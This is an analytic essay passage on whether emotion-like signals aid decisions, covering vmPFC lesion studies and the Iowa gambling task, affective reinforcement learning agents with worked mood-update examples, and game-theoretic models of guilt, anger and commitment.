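Damasio's theory can accommodate these results in two ways. Every group still has some bodily feedback, such as hormones in the blood or sensations from the face, and the brain can simulate bodily changes through the "as-if" loop. Dunn and colleagues complain that nobody could shut down all of these routes at once, which makes the theory very hard to disprove. Patients with autonomic failure are still difficult for the theory to explain. Scans of people who have had the condition for a long time show less grey matter in brain regions that monitor the body, so their as-if loop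 may be damaged too. Bechara has also suggested that people rely on the body itself when outcomes are uncertain and on the as-if loop when they are predictable. If so, patients with little bodily feedback should struggle with the card game, because its outcomes are uncertain.

According to Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues, supporters of the theory concede that the evidence for the body loop is its weakest part. If the as-if loop guides most choices, the claim that the signal is bodily amounts to a claim about which brain regions take part, and whether the player's palms sweat would matter little to her choices.

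### Knowing the bad decks and choosing them anyway

The patients with vmPFC damage remain the strongest evidence for Damasio's view. In their reply, Bechara and colleagues asked why patients who know which decks are bad don't have skin reactions, if those reactions merely follow from knowledge. Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. The damage may cut the connections from knowledge to both choice and the skin, so the good choices and the skin reactions would disappear together even though neither causes the other.

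The Iowa group first described the patients as insensitive to the future, because they seemed to prefer a quick $100 to their long-term interest. Maia and McClelland object that the game contains no delayed penalties. The penalty comes on the same card as the win, so even a player who cares only about the next card should prefer deck D, which gains $25 on average, to deck B, which loses $25.

They think it more likely that the patients have trouble with reversal, which means giving up a choice that used to be rewarded. In a simple test of reversal, a person learns that touching one pattern on a screen earns points and touching another loses them, and then the experimenter swaps the two. Patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed, but many went on touching the old pattern. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2003 that patients whose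 damage was confined to the vmPFC learned the first rule normally and had trouble only after the swap.

Fellows and Farah then applied this idea to the card game. They kept the same cards but shuffled their order so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with vmPFC damage now did about as well as healthy people. This is hard to explain if the patients can't value risky options at all, because the shuffled game has the same long-run payoffs and uncertainty. It makes sense if they struggle to abandon decks A and B after those decks have paid well. The patient groups in this research are small, however, so a modest remaining deficit could have gone unnoticed.

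Bechara and colleagues replied that reversal needs an emotional signal to stop the old response, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They added that many vmPFC patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also requires people to drop a rule that has stopped working. Dunn and colleagues answer the first point with evidence that reversal doesn't require an intact amygdala, which is central to Damasio's account of emotion. They also describe evidence that supports the Iowa group. Some patients with schizophrenia learned the standard card game normally but fell to chance when the experimenters later swapped the good and bad decks. The standard game therefore seems to require something other than reversal, or at most an easy form of it.

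Other explanations are harder to exclude. The patients may be too apathetic to avoid losing play money, though their skin did react when they lost. Damage to the upper, outer part of the frontal lobes can also impair play, perhaps because it weakens working memory. One patient with frontal damage played badly even though his emotional reactions were largely normal, which suggests that missing markers aren't the only cause of failure. About 20% of healthy adults also do badly at the game.

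The evidence best supports the claim about the vmPFC, but in a narrower form than Damasio's. People with a damaged vmPFC can make good choices. They did so in the shuffled game, and similar patients did better than healthy people in Shiv's coin-toss investments. But many people with this damage can't change a habitual choice when the facts change, even if they can say what the facts are. Patients who have more trouble changing their choices in this way also have more trouble in daily life.

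Some patients know that deck B is bad and can say so, but this knowledge doesn't change their choices. This bears on the argument that affect is redundant because an agent could store the value of each option, since a correct value is useful only if it controls the choice. In healthy people, something connects knowledge to choice, and it may well be an affect-like state in the brain. But the experiments are equally consistent with an ordinary value estimate that the vmPFC updates after each card, which requires neither a racing heart nor a feeling of dread.

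## Do artificial agents learn or choose better with an affect-like signal?

A programmer can run an artificial agent once with an affect-like signal and once without, then compare the scores. A better score with the signal may still prove little, because the signal may carry information that the other version lacks or do a job that engineers already do by other means, such as an exploration bonus (extra credit for trying options the agent knows little about).

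### Reward prediction errors

Most of these signals start from the reward prediction error, the gap between what an agent got and what it expected. In Q-learning it is

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in it. If the agent expected 10 fruits from a tree and found 20, and no further reward follows, δ is +10.

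People's moods seem to follow reward prediction errors. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a gambling experiment, repeated by smartphone with 18,420 people, in which happiness depended less on total winnings than on whether things were going better than expected. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also found, in four gambling datasets, that surprise at a gamble's outcome affected mood more than the gamble's expected value did.

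An ordinary Q-learning agent uses each prediction error once, to correct one value estimate. The question is whether it would learn or choose better if it also turned its errors into a lasting internal state.

### How designers have added affect

Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning agents by 2017. Some designers added affect to the reward. For example, a robot might get extra reward whenever its well-being rises, so it gets this reward for charging when its battery is low but not when it is full. Others used affect to control how the agent learns and explores. In one system, fear set the learning rate and anger set how randomly the agent chose. In others, frustration made the agent switch to a different behaviour. More recent designs use affect to select which past situations the agent revisits.

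The agents with emotions generally earned more or learned faster than those without. But Moerland and colleagues point out that two of these agents used a rough measure of their distance from the goal that the comparison agents lacked. They also found no researchers who had reused another group's emotional test scenario.

In the survey, whether a signal counts as an emotion can depend on what researchers call it. In 1982, Stevo Bozinovski built an agent whose "emotion" was the total reward it expected from an action, which later researchers called a Q-value. In 2015, another group trained two internal signals to help a robot navigate and named them only afterwards, so the names had no effect on how it drove. They called one "happy" because it rose with progress and made the robot faster, and the other "fear" because it rose with pain and novelty and slowed the robot down.

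### Mood as an estimate of momentum

Eldar and colleagues propose a job for mood that ordinary Q-learning does badly. Suppose an animal has learned what each tree in a valley yields, and then rain makes them all more fruitful. A standard learner has to discover this tree by tree. A good mood, built up from several pleasant surprises in a row, could tell it that things are improving generally. Their rule has two parts:

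v ← v + η × (r + f × m − v)

m ← m + η′ × ((r − v) − m)

Here v is the estimate for the tree the animal is visiting, r is the fruit it finds, and m is its mood, a running average of recent surprises. The rates η and η′ set how fast the estimate and the mood change, and f sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. Both lines use the estimate from before the visit.

Suppose four trees, each valued at 10, all now yield 20. Let η be 0.2, η′ be 0.5 and f be 1, and let mood start at zero. At the first tree the surprise is 10, so the estimate rises to 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 and mood rises to 5. At the second, the estimate rises to 10 + 0.2 × (10 + 5) = 13. The estimates for the third and fourth trees rise to 13.5 and 13.75. Without mood, each estimate would rise only to 12. The table gives the average estimate as the animal keeps circling the four trees.

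| Rounds completed | No mood, η = 0.2 | Mood, η = 0.2 | No mood, η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 18.9 | 18.5 |

The comparison between the first two columns is fair because both learners see the same fruit, and mood adds only one extra number and a little arithmetic. But in the last column, a learner with no mood can do about as well by learning faster. Like any fast learner, it makes noisier estimates when nothing is changing (here, with roughly double the variance). Mood has a large effect only while the surprises continue in the same direction.

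Mood also helps when a single tree keeps improving, as in spring. If the yield rises by 1 at every visit, the plain learner's estimate with η = 0.2 ends up 5 below the yield, while the estimate of the learner with mood ends up 2.5 below.

None of this would change if a programmer called m a "trend estimate". Eldar and colleagues derive the rule from a statistical model of an environment whose rewards have momentum. An exploration bonus couldn't replace m, though, because m doesn't track which trees the animal has neglected.

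The benefit depends on the trees changing together. Suppose only the first tree improves and the other three still yield 10. The animal's good mood carries over, so it now values those three at 11, 10.5 and 10.25. This error is incidental affect, and it comes from the same arithmetic that helped when it rained. An agent can't keep the benefit and avoid the error unless it knows which of its options share a cause.

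### When the mood swings

The larger danger is in f. Take a single tree that the animal values at 10 and that now yields 20 at every visit, and set both rates to 0.5. The estimates after each visit are:

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 15 | 20 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 20 |
| f = 4 | 15 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 24.4 | 7.2 | 1.7 |

With f = 1, the estimate overshoots a little and settles. With f = 4, it jumps to 27.5 on the second visit, because the tree yields only 5 more than expected but a mood of 5 adds another 20. The actual yield is now below the estimate, so mood falls and lowers the estimate too. By the sixth visit, the animal values the tree at less than 2, even though it has yielded 20 every time. At these rates, the swings die out if f is below 3 and grow if it is above 3.

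The limit is lower if mood responds to the reward as the animal perceives it. A good mood then makes the fruit look better, which improves the mood further. With both rates at 0.5, the limit falls from 3 to 1.5. In general it becomes

1 + η/η′ − η

so an agent that updates its estimates slowly and its mood quickly has very little room. With η at 0.1 and η′ at 0.5, the limit is 1.1. Eldar and colleagues name the same combination, slow learning with a fast and powerful mood, as a possible source of emotional instability.

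Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, simulated an agent of this kind. Mood stays between −1 and 1, and multiplies the reward instead of adding to it. Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, write the rule as

perceived reward = r × fᵐ

so here f = 1 means that mood has no effect. The agent received a reward of exactly 10, 500 times in a row. With f = 1.2, that reward never looked better than 12 or worse than 8.3, yet the estimate and the mood kept swinging and never settled. The swings need a first surprise to set them off, but after that they need no change in the world at all.

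Eldar and Niv also looked for this effect in people. Their 56 participants played slot machines for small rewards, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set of machines. In a final test, people who had described their moods as unstable preferred the second set if they had won on the wheel and the first set if they had lost. People with stable moods showed no such bias, which counts somewhat against the idea that mood helps people learn. But the machines' odds didn't improve or worsen together, so there was no overall trend that mood could have helped participants detect.

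An affect-like signal can therefore stabilize an agent or destabilize it, and a single setting may determine which. An agent that tracks a real trend with f = 1 could perform very badly with f = 4.

### Agents that are never satisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, put the affect into the reward itself. Their agents learn from

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

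where r is the real reward, Q is what the agent expected from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer supplies. The second term makes the agent get used to good things, and the third makes it dissatisfied with anything below ρ. The researchers scored every agent on real reward alone, and searched for the weights and settings that suited each type best. The table gives average scores in a grid of 49 squares, one of which holds food. (Agents lived twice as long in the second task, so the rows can't be compared with each other.)

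| | Real reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level steers the agent away from squares it has already found empty. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square counts as a reward of −0.95, so the agent lowers that square's value and moves to untried squares, which are still valued at zero. The ordinary agent values all empty squares at zero and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

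Too much dissatisfaction does harm. In a larger grid, the agent restarted somewhere else after reaching the food. In a version where it always restarted in the same area, an agent that only made comparisons gave the starting squares such low values that it began to avoid the food and circle nearby squares. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because after enough disappointment an empty square was no worse than the agent expected.

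These agents needed almost no extra computation, but they had more information. In the first task, the best aspiration level was 0.9 and the food was worth 1, so the designer had in effect given the agent the value of the best reward available, which the ordinary agent had to learn.

The gain also survives renaming, and more completely than Dubey and colleagues suggest. Take the comparison term first. If a task never ends, subtracting a fixed ρ from every reward leads to exactly the same choices as leaving the rewards alone and starting every estimate at

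ρ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and ρ at 0.95, the starting value is 95. Engineers call this optimistic initialisation and use it to encourage exploration. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic initialisation, but the two match exactly with a fixed aspiration level and this starting value.

The expectation term can also be rewritten, as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + w₂ and dividing γ by the same amount. A weight of 0.1 lowers a γ of 0.99 to 0.9, which makes the agent more short-sighted, so it abandons a place where the food used to be sooner. The researchers tuned the ordinary agent's learning rate but never its γ. With the right learning rate, γ and starting estimates, an ordinary agent would have matched their dissatisfied agent at every step.

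An aspiration level that changes over time is harder to replace. In a test with ten slot machines whose payoffs drifted constantly, an agent whose aspirations rose at every step earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for the ordinary agent and 30,880 for one with fixed aspirations. Here too, the designers had found the best schedule by searching.

The researchers also tested UCB, a method with a real exploration bonus. It picks the machine with the highest estimate plus a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries that machine. When payoffs never changed, UCB earned 4,876, ahead of the best comparison agent's 4,796. When the researchers shuffled the payoffs halfway through, the comparison agents did better than UCB from then on. But standard UCB assumes fixed payoffs, and a bonus designed for changing payoffs would have been harder to beat.

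### Borrowing excitement from expert drivers

In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) used affect to choose which situations a program should revisit. The program, Go-Blend, learns a car racing game by keeping an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, tries 25 more actions and saves anything new or better. It normally picks at random, but in the experiment it favoured situations reached by drives whose predicted arousal closely followed that of expert human players. Those players had recorded how excited they felt while watching their own races.

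The program scored an average of 12.33 out of 16 when it picked at random, 13.33 when it was guided by arousal, and 12.67 when it was guided by arousal but also favoured situations it had seldom picked. Each average comes from only three runs, and the margins of error (0.53 either way) overlap. A one-point lead is far too little to support the paper's claim that the result validates Damasio's hypothesis in games.

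All versions had the same 500,000 rounds of exploration, but their information differed. The arousal guide came from 27 experts who had all achieved the full score, so it included information about how a good race goes. In related experiments, agents that imitated the arousal of weak players didn't become competent. The researchers could have tested whether arousal mattered by guiding the search with something unemotional from the same experts, such as their speed. If that had worked as well, the gain would have come from the experts' knowledge of racing. The guide drew the program towards situations that resembled the experts' races, whether or not those situations were new, so it shouldn't be called an exploration bonus.

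A version of the Go-Blend agent that tried to maximise arousal for its own sake scored 3 because it kept swerving off the road.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has produced more designs than fair tests. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) compared navigating agents with and without a "motivational signal", using the same random seed for both so that they faced the same random conditions. By the hundredth attempt, agents with the signal were heading for the target while the others still wandered. With only one seed, we can't tell how reliable that difference is. An exploration bonus would have made the agents wander more, so a better baseline would be an agent that simply explores less as it gains experience.

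Affect can also determine what an agent remembers. Li and colleagues describe a network that stores emotional coordinates with each memory. Its accuracy was 51.1% on one dataset and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for versions without affect. The coordinates were extra information, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from affect or from having more information. *CosmoCore-Evo* (2025) describes a program that attaches affective tags to an agent's attempts at writing code and replays the error-prone ones more often. These tags would need to work better than the size of the prediction error, which other agents already use to choose what to replay.

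*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses a better-controlled design. One version of the agent recomputes its affective state every turn and stores nothing. A second stores the state and feeds it into the next turn, but without momentum, so the state can change direction immediately. Comparing both with an agent whose state has momentum separates the effects of having a state, keeping it between turns, and giving it momentum, which most studies vary together. Eldar's model suggests that momentum produces both the benefit and the swings.

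*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that results in this field typically come from single runs, without controls or any measure of variability. It describes some results as trivial, since an agent that loses reward for being near a threat will keep away from it. It also argues that an agent whose value estimates give too much weight to harm may freeze, avoid things it should approach or repeat itself, while too much weight on reward can make it reckless. In its own experiments, adjusting the same setting in opposite directions produced behaviour resembling anxiety and mania.

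## Does an emotional disposition pay when others cannot see it or can fake it?

A mood can help an agent that acts alone. On the commitment view, guilt and anger help mainly by changing what other people do, but other people may miss these emotions or be fooled by fake ones. Whether a disposition to guilt or anger benefits an agent therefore depends on how well others can tell who has it.

### How accurate partners have to be

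Consider a simple trust game. An investor decides whether to hand money to a trustee. If she keeps it, he gets 0. If she hands it over, he gets r for honouring her trust and t for cheating, where t is larger than r. Some trustees have a conscience and always honour trust, and the others always cheat. The investor forms an impression of the trustee, which is right with probability q, and trusts him if the impression is good. On average,

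- an honest trustee earns q × r
- a cheat earns (1 − q) × t

Suppose an investor judges correctly whether a trustee is honest with probability q, and trusts only those she judges honest. A trusted trustee earns r if he is honest and t if he cheats, and an untrusted one earns nothing. Honest trustees earn more on average than cheats if q is greater than t/(r + t). With r = 2 and t = 3, q has to exceed 0.6. If the investor is right half the time, honest trustees earn 1 on average and cheats earn 1.5. If she is right 70% of the time, honest trustees earn 1.4 and cheats earn 0.9.

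Investors have to be right more often as the gain from cheating grows. They have to be right 75% of the time if cheating pays 6, and 90% of the time if it pays 18. A conscience is therefore harder to sustain where a single betrayal could bring a large gain.

Investors may also be better at recognising honest trustees than at recognising cheats. If they trust a share a of honest trustees and a share b of cheats, honest trustees earn more than cheats when a/b is greater than t/r, which is 1.5 here. An investor who trusts 90% of honest trustees and 70% of cheats rarely turns away an honest one, but cheats still earn 2.1 on average and honest trustees 1.8.

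All this assumes that the investor gains by following her impressions. Suppose she gains 2 from an honest trustee and loses 2 to a cheat, and is right 70% of the time. If more than 70% of trustees are honest, even someone who makes a bad impression is probably honest, so she trusts everyone and cheats do better. If fewer than 30% are honest, even someone who makes a good impression is probably a cheat, so she trusts nobody. Between those limits she follows her impressions and honest trustees do better. A population that starts with more than 30% honest trustees therefore settles at 70%, a mixture like the one in Frank's model. If investors are right only 55% of the time, the honest share falls to 45%, and investors then stop trusting anyone.

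### How well people judge strangers

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how accurately people predict whether others will cooperate. Students talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted what they would do. Players cooperated 73.7% of the time, so random guesses of defection would have been right 26.3% of the time. The students' predictions of defection were right 56.8% of the time, and their predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time.

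These figures imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and 60% of those who defected. The ratio is 1.49, just below the 1.5 that the trust game requires. If investors judged trustees equally well, honest trustees would earn 1.78 and cheats 1.79. Half an hour of conversation would therefore make honesty earn about as much as cheating, and a slightly larger temptation to cheat would make it earn less.

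Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We Can See Inside*, found that players made accurate predictions in games they knew about before they talked. The players may have relied more on what people said about the game than on any sign of emotion. An agreement to cooperate, or reluctance to make one, could be informative even if neither player showed any feeling.

People do worse when they have only a statement to judge. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which pooled many experiments, found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so they believed 53% of the lies. At those rates, honest trustees would earn 1.22 and cheats 1.59. People may show this "truth bias" because, without useful cues, they make an educated guess based on the fact that most communication is honest, a possibility Stel and van Dijk discuss in *Response* (2021). That guess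 may be sensible for the listener, but it makes both honest people and liars more likely to be believed, and honesty pays only if the gap between their chances is large enough.

Smiles may be a useful cue to who will cooperate. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which players talked before a single prisoner's dilemma while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers separated "felt" smiles, which contract a muscle around the eyes and are supposedly sincere, from "non-felt" ones. People who smiled more, with either kind of smile, were more likely to cooperate. But people whose partners smiled more were not reliably more cooperative. They may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage.

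None of these experiments tests Frank's stronger claim, that people can judge friends they have known for years. People may well judge friends more accurately, but friends are also more likely to meet again, which gives even a person without a conscience a reason to behave well.

### When people fake the signal

A cheat can also learn to look honest. Suppose investors are right about ordinary trustees 70% of the time, and a mimic makes a good impression as often as an honest trustee does. The mimic earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, minus the cost of the act, while an honest trustee earns 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Mimicry therefore pays better than honesty if the act costs less than 0.7. If mimics replace the ordinary cheats, a good impression no longer helps investors tell honest trustees from cheats, and they can rely only on the share of honest people in the population.

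Experiments with an actress show that acted expressions can influence people. In one that Reed and DeScioli describe, a player could give up to 30 fish, each worth a cent, to someone who claimed to have lost her catch in a storm. People gave about 17 fish if she looked sad and 11 if her expression was neutral. When the experimenters confirmed that the loss was real, her expression no longer made a significant difference. Her sadness seems to have increased giving by making her claim more believable, not just by arousing pity.

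In another experiment, a scout told an explorer which direction some warriors were coming from. Players knew that the scout had only a 25% chance of being loyal, and they earned 50 cents for correctly judging whether she was telling the truth. A quarter of them believed her when her face was neutral, and 39% did when she looked afraid. If her expression carried no information, believing her earned 12.5 cents on average and disbelieving her earned 37.5 cents, so players persuaded by the fearful face gave up 25 cents on average. A fearful face did little to make players believe a merchant who claimed that his cart contained no stolen gold, which suggests that people take fear as evidence of danger and not of honesty in general.

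Faking an emotion can be riskier in a negotiation, where the other side has time to notice. A review by Van Kleef and colleagues finds that people in competitive settings respond to another person's emotions mainly by drawing strategic inferences, such as judging the other side's limits from its anger. *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compared negotiators who put on an angry expression with others who showed no emotion. The other side found the faked anger inauthentic, trusted the negotiator less and demanded more. Anger had the opposite effect when negotiators had worked themselves up until they felt it.

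The negotiators who actually became angry were more persuasive than those who only looked angry, which is some of the best evidence that the state itself matters. But they had made themselves angry on purpose. Someone who can do that can use anger as a tactic, and may be able to drop it before having to carry out the threat.

### When nobody can see the disposition

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only her own. Economists have shown that when preferences evolve among people who meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, the only stable outcomes are Nash equilibria in material payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved a general version of this result in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Guilt or anger may still exist in such a population, but neither can keep an outcome stable if a selfish person would gain by acting differently.

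The result affects guilt and anger differently. In the trust game, an honest trustee gets 2 and could get 3 by cheating, so trust followed by honesty isn't an equilibrium. A conscience that nobody can see lowers its owner's payoff by 1 each time, unless it makes up the loss by helping her resist her own temptations. In the grabbing game, sharing is an equilibrium if the second player would punish a grab, so even a temper that nobody can see can support it.

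But an unseen temper also protects people who don't have one. Suppose 80% of second players are hot-tempered. A first player who grabs expects 0.2 × $17 = $3.40, less than the $7 she gets by sharing, so she shares with everyone, including calm players. If one first player in 20 grabs by mistake, a hot-tempered player punishes her and gets nothing, while a calm one accepts $3. Calm players therefore earn 15 cents more per game on average. If the type that earns more becomes more common, the proportion of hot-tempered players falls. Once it drops below 59%, first players earn more by grabbing, and hot-tempered players do much worse. Separating people into groups, as in Herold's model, can change this, because members of an angrier group suffer fewer grabs.

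Responders who reject unfair offers seem to provide this kind of protection. If 65% would reject $2 out of $10, in line with the rejection rates described earlier, a proposer who offers $2 earns 0.35 × $8 = $2.80 on average, compared with about $5 for an even split. A selfish proposer should therefore make fair offers to strangers. A calm responder benefits just as much from these offers, without giving up money to punish unfair ones.

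In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (2007), Koenigs and Tranel found that seven patients with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than the comparison groups did. This complicates the idea that rejections come from the emotional system Damasio studied, because if the damage simply removed emotion, the patients should have accepted more unfair offers. They may have been less able to control their anger. Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino (2009) found evidence for a different explanation. Their patients also rejected more unfair offers when the money was an abstract sum payable later, but not when the cash was in front of them, so the damage may have made them value money less when they couldn't see it. Under either explanation, rejecting an unfair offer doesn't require an intact vmPFC, and a person who rejects one may be failing to value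 the money as well as insisting on fairness.

### Rare glimpses and vague impressions

Dispositions are seldom completely hidden, and even a rare glimpse of one can matter if it is clear enough. Suppose everyone in a population cheats and earns 2 in the restaurant game. A few newcomers arrive who cooperate only when they are certain they have met another newcomer. If that happens in one of every 100 meetings between newcomers, they earn 4 in that meeting and average 2.02 with one another. They still earn 2 against the cheats, so they can slowly spread.

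In a strict Nash equilibrium, anyone who changed their choice alone would do worse. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals a person's preferences can destabilize even such an equilibrium, however rarely people see the signal. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proved that if the signal carries almost no information, all strict Nash equilibria remain stable, no matter how often people see it.

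Suppose the newcomers in the restaurant game act on a hunch that is right 55% of the time. They mistake 45% of cheats for honest people and get 0 from each instead of 2, which lowers their average payoff by 0.9 per meeting. They are too few to make up for this loss by meeting each other. A rare signal that can't be faked, such as a blush, may therefore do more for cooperation than a constant but unreliable one, such as a trustworthy-looking face.

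People may also evolve the ability to hide their preferences. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models preferences and the ability to deceive as evolving together. Greater cognitive sophistication directly reduces a person's fitness, but it lets them deceive less sophisticated opponents in some of their encounters. In the others, people see each other's preferences.

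In this model, an outcome in which everyone behaves alike is stable essentially only if it is an efficient Nash equilibrium. Universal honesty in the restaurant is not an equilibrium, because either partner would gain by cheating. Mixed populations can last, where some people are better at deception than others and some choices aren't in equilibrium. A conscience might survive in such a population, but the model gives no reason to expect everyone to have one.

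### Which game are they playing?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the game theory behind Frank's account, which they argue depends on "constrained maximisation", an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser always picks the act that benefits her most at the time, whereas a constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that rational people would choose to become constrained maximisers because others would then trust them. His argument requires people's character to be only "translucent", meaning that others can judge it better than chance, rather than fully visible.

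The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out her intention to cooperate when, at the moment of choice, she would gain by ignoring it. The economist Ken Binmore argues that nobody should, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma by definition prefers to defect. According to the encyclopedia's *Game Theory*, his point is that if a player cares enough about something else to cooperate, the payoffs should include it, and she is then playing a different game. Ross and Dumouchel accept this criticism and call it devastating.

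Suppose a partner in the restaurant game feels guilty when she cheats an honest friend, and the guilt lowers her payoff from 6 to 3. She still gets 4 if both are honest and 2 if both cheat. She now prefers to be honest if her friend is honest and to cheat if her friend cheats. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

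An assurance game has two equilibria, so guilt removes the temptation but not the mistrust. Let p be the probability that the friend will be honest, and let G be the guilt. Being honest is worth 4p. Cheating is worth

(6 − G) × p + 2 × (1 − p)

so honesty is better when p is greater than 2/G. With guilt of 3, the partner has to be at least two-thirds sure of her friend. With guilt of 5, she needs to be only 40% sure. Two people with a conscience can therefore both cheat because neither knows that the other has one.

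Ross and Dumouchel think emotions can be useful here. They describe emotions as social signals rather than inner states. The meaning of these signals, like that of words, depends on conventions a culture has developed. Such signals can help people settle which game they are playing. A warm greeting between the two friends could establish that neither wants to cheat, and it could then make sense for both to be honest. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination*, an earlier conference paper on the same theory, adds that emotions are especially useful in bargaining, where they convey how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another.

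Frank replied in the same journal with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*, and Ross and Dumouchel answered with *Sincerity Is Just Consistency*. Judging by the titles, they still disagree about whether partners detect a feeling or only a pattern in someone's behavior.

The criticism corrects Frank's description of the game, but the problem he was trying to solve remains. A conscience can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game for the person who has it, but a cheat still earns 6 in money against her. That 6 matters if money or children determine which dispositions spread. Models in the tradition of Güth and Yaari already separate feelings from material results, so they don't need constrained maximisation, and the accuracy threshold applies to them too.

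Treating emotions as conventional signals also leaves unexplained what keeps the signals roughly honest when people can gain by faking them. Two people who both want to cooperate have no reason to mislead each other, but a cheat gains by greeting his victim warmly, and a bargainer gains by exaggerating how much she minds a low offer. Some state inside the agent must also lead her to act as she signaled, whether or not we call that state an emotion.

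Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for honest people whom cheats exploit by accident and by working out limits on how translucent people can be, but still found it defective as an account of rational choice. He suggested that it may work only for a single person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Rational partners would respond to the share of honest people, as the investor does when she stops relying on her impressions. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing rational cooperators as constrained maximisers. In his later view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, they aim for outcomes where nobody could gain without making someone else worse off.

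### When two committed agents meet

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly can't swerve will win against one who can. Two drivers who can't swerve will crash, even if each knows the other's disposition.

The same thing happens when people divide a resource. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Greedies" demand two-thirds and "Modests" demand one-third. A Greedy is like someone whose temper won't let her accept less. In a population of Modests she gets two-thirds every time, twice what they get. But when two Greedies meet, they fight and both get nothing. As Greedies spread, they meet each other more often, and once they make up half the population they average one-third, the same as the Modests and less than the half everyone would get if everyone demanded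 half.

A stubborn temper therefore loses its advantage as it becomes common. If each Greedy also loses an extra third of the resource in a fight, Greedies make up only a third of the population, but the average payoff is still one-third, because that is what a Modest gets from everyone. Being able to see a rival's temper doesn't solve this either. A person who yields whenever she sees that her rival is stubborn avoids fights, but she gives others a reason to become stubborn.

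Commitments can also fail because people keep them secret. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but doesn't tell the Americans about it. The machine therefore can't deter them from attacking, but it will still go off if they do. A hidden temper has the same problem when such tempers are too uncommon for others to expect one. It doesn't prevent the offence, and retaliating then leaves the person worse off.

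### Commitment without emotion

People and organisations can commit themselves without any of these feelings. A contract can do for the trustee what the lawyer's deposit did in the grabbing game. If cheating makes him forfeit more than 1, an investor who has read the contract and believes a court will enforce it doesn't need to judge his character.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two poachers who can't rely on the law to enforce their agreement. The first drives an antelope towards the second, who shoots it, loads it onto a truck and could then drive off with it. To prevent this, the first poacher fits the truck with an alarm that only he can turn off. The second welcomes the alarm, because without it the first would not have agreed to the hunt. Guilt could also keep the second poacher from taking the antelope, but the first can't check for guilt before the hunt as he can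 check an alarm.

Reputation can replace conscience when people deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each deal is followed by another with probability p, and an investor who learns that the trustee has cheated never trusts him again. An honest trustee earns 2 / (1 − p) in total, which is more than the 3 he would get by cheating at once if p is greater than one-third. If cheating would earn him 20, p has to exceed 0.9. Clients can reduce the temptation by paying builders weekly, so that the builders never hold much money for work they haven't done.

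This works even if the trustee feels nothing, provided investors know his record. Governments and companies commonly commit themselves the same way. A government may refuse to bargain for hostages, even when it would like to, so that terrorists have less reason to take more hostages. Moral emotions are "extremely useful for maintaining commitment" but not necessary for it, according to the same encyclopedia entry.

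Guilt is most useful as a commitment device where reputation fails, in a last deal or a single meeting that nobody else will hear about. It is also hardest to assess there, because a stranger has no record to check. Reputation and guilt can support each other. People suffer when others gossip about them, and someone who builds a good name for selfish reasons may become generous by habit, even when nobody is looking.

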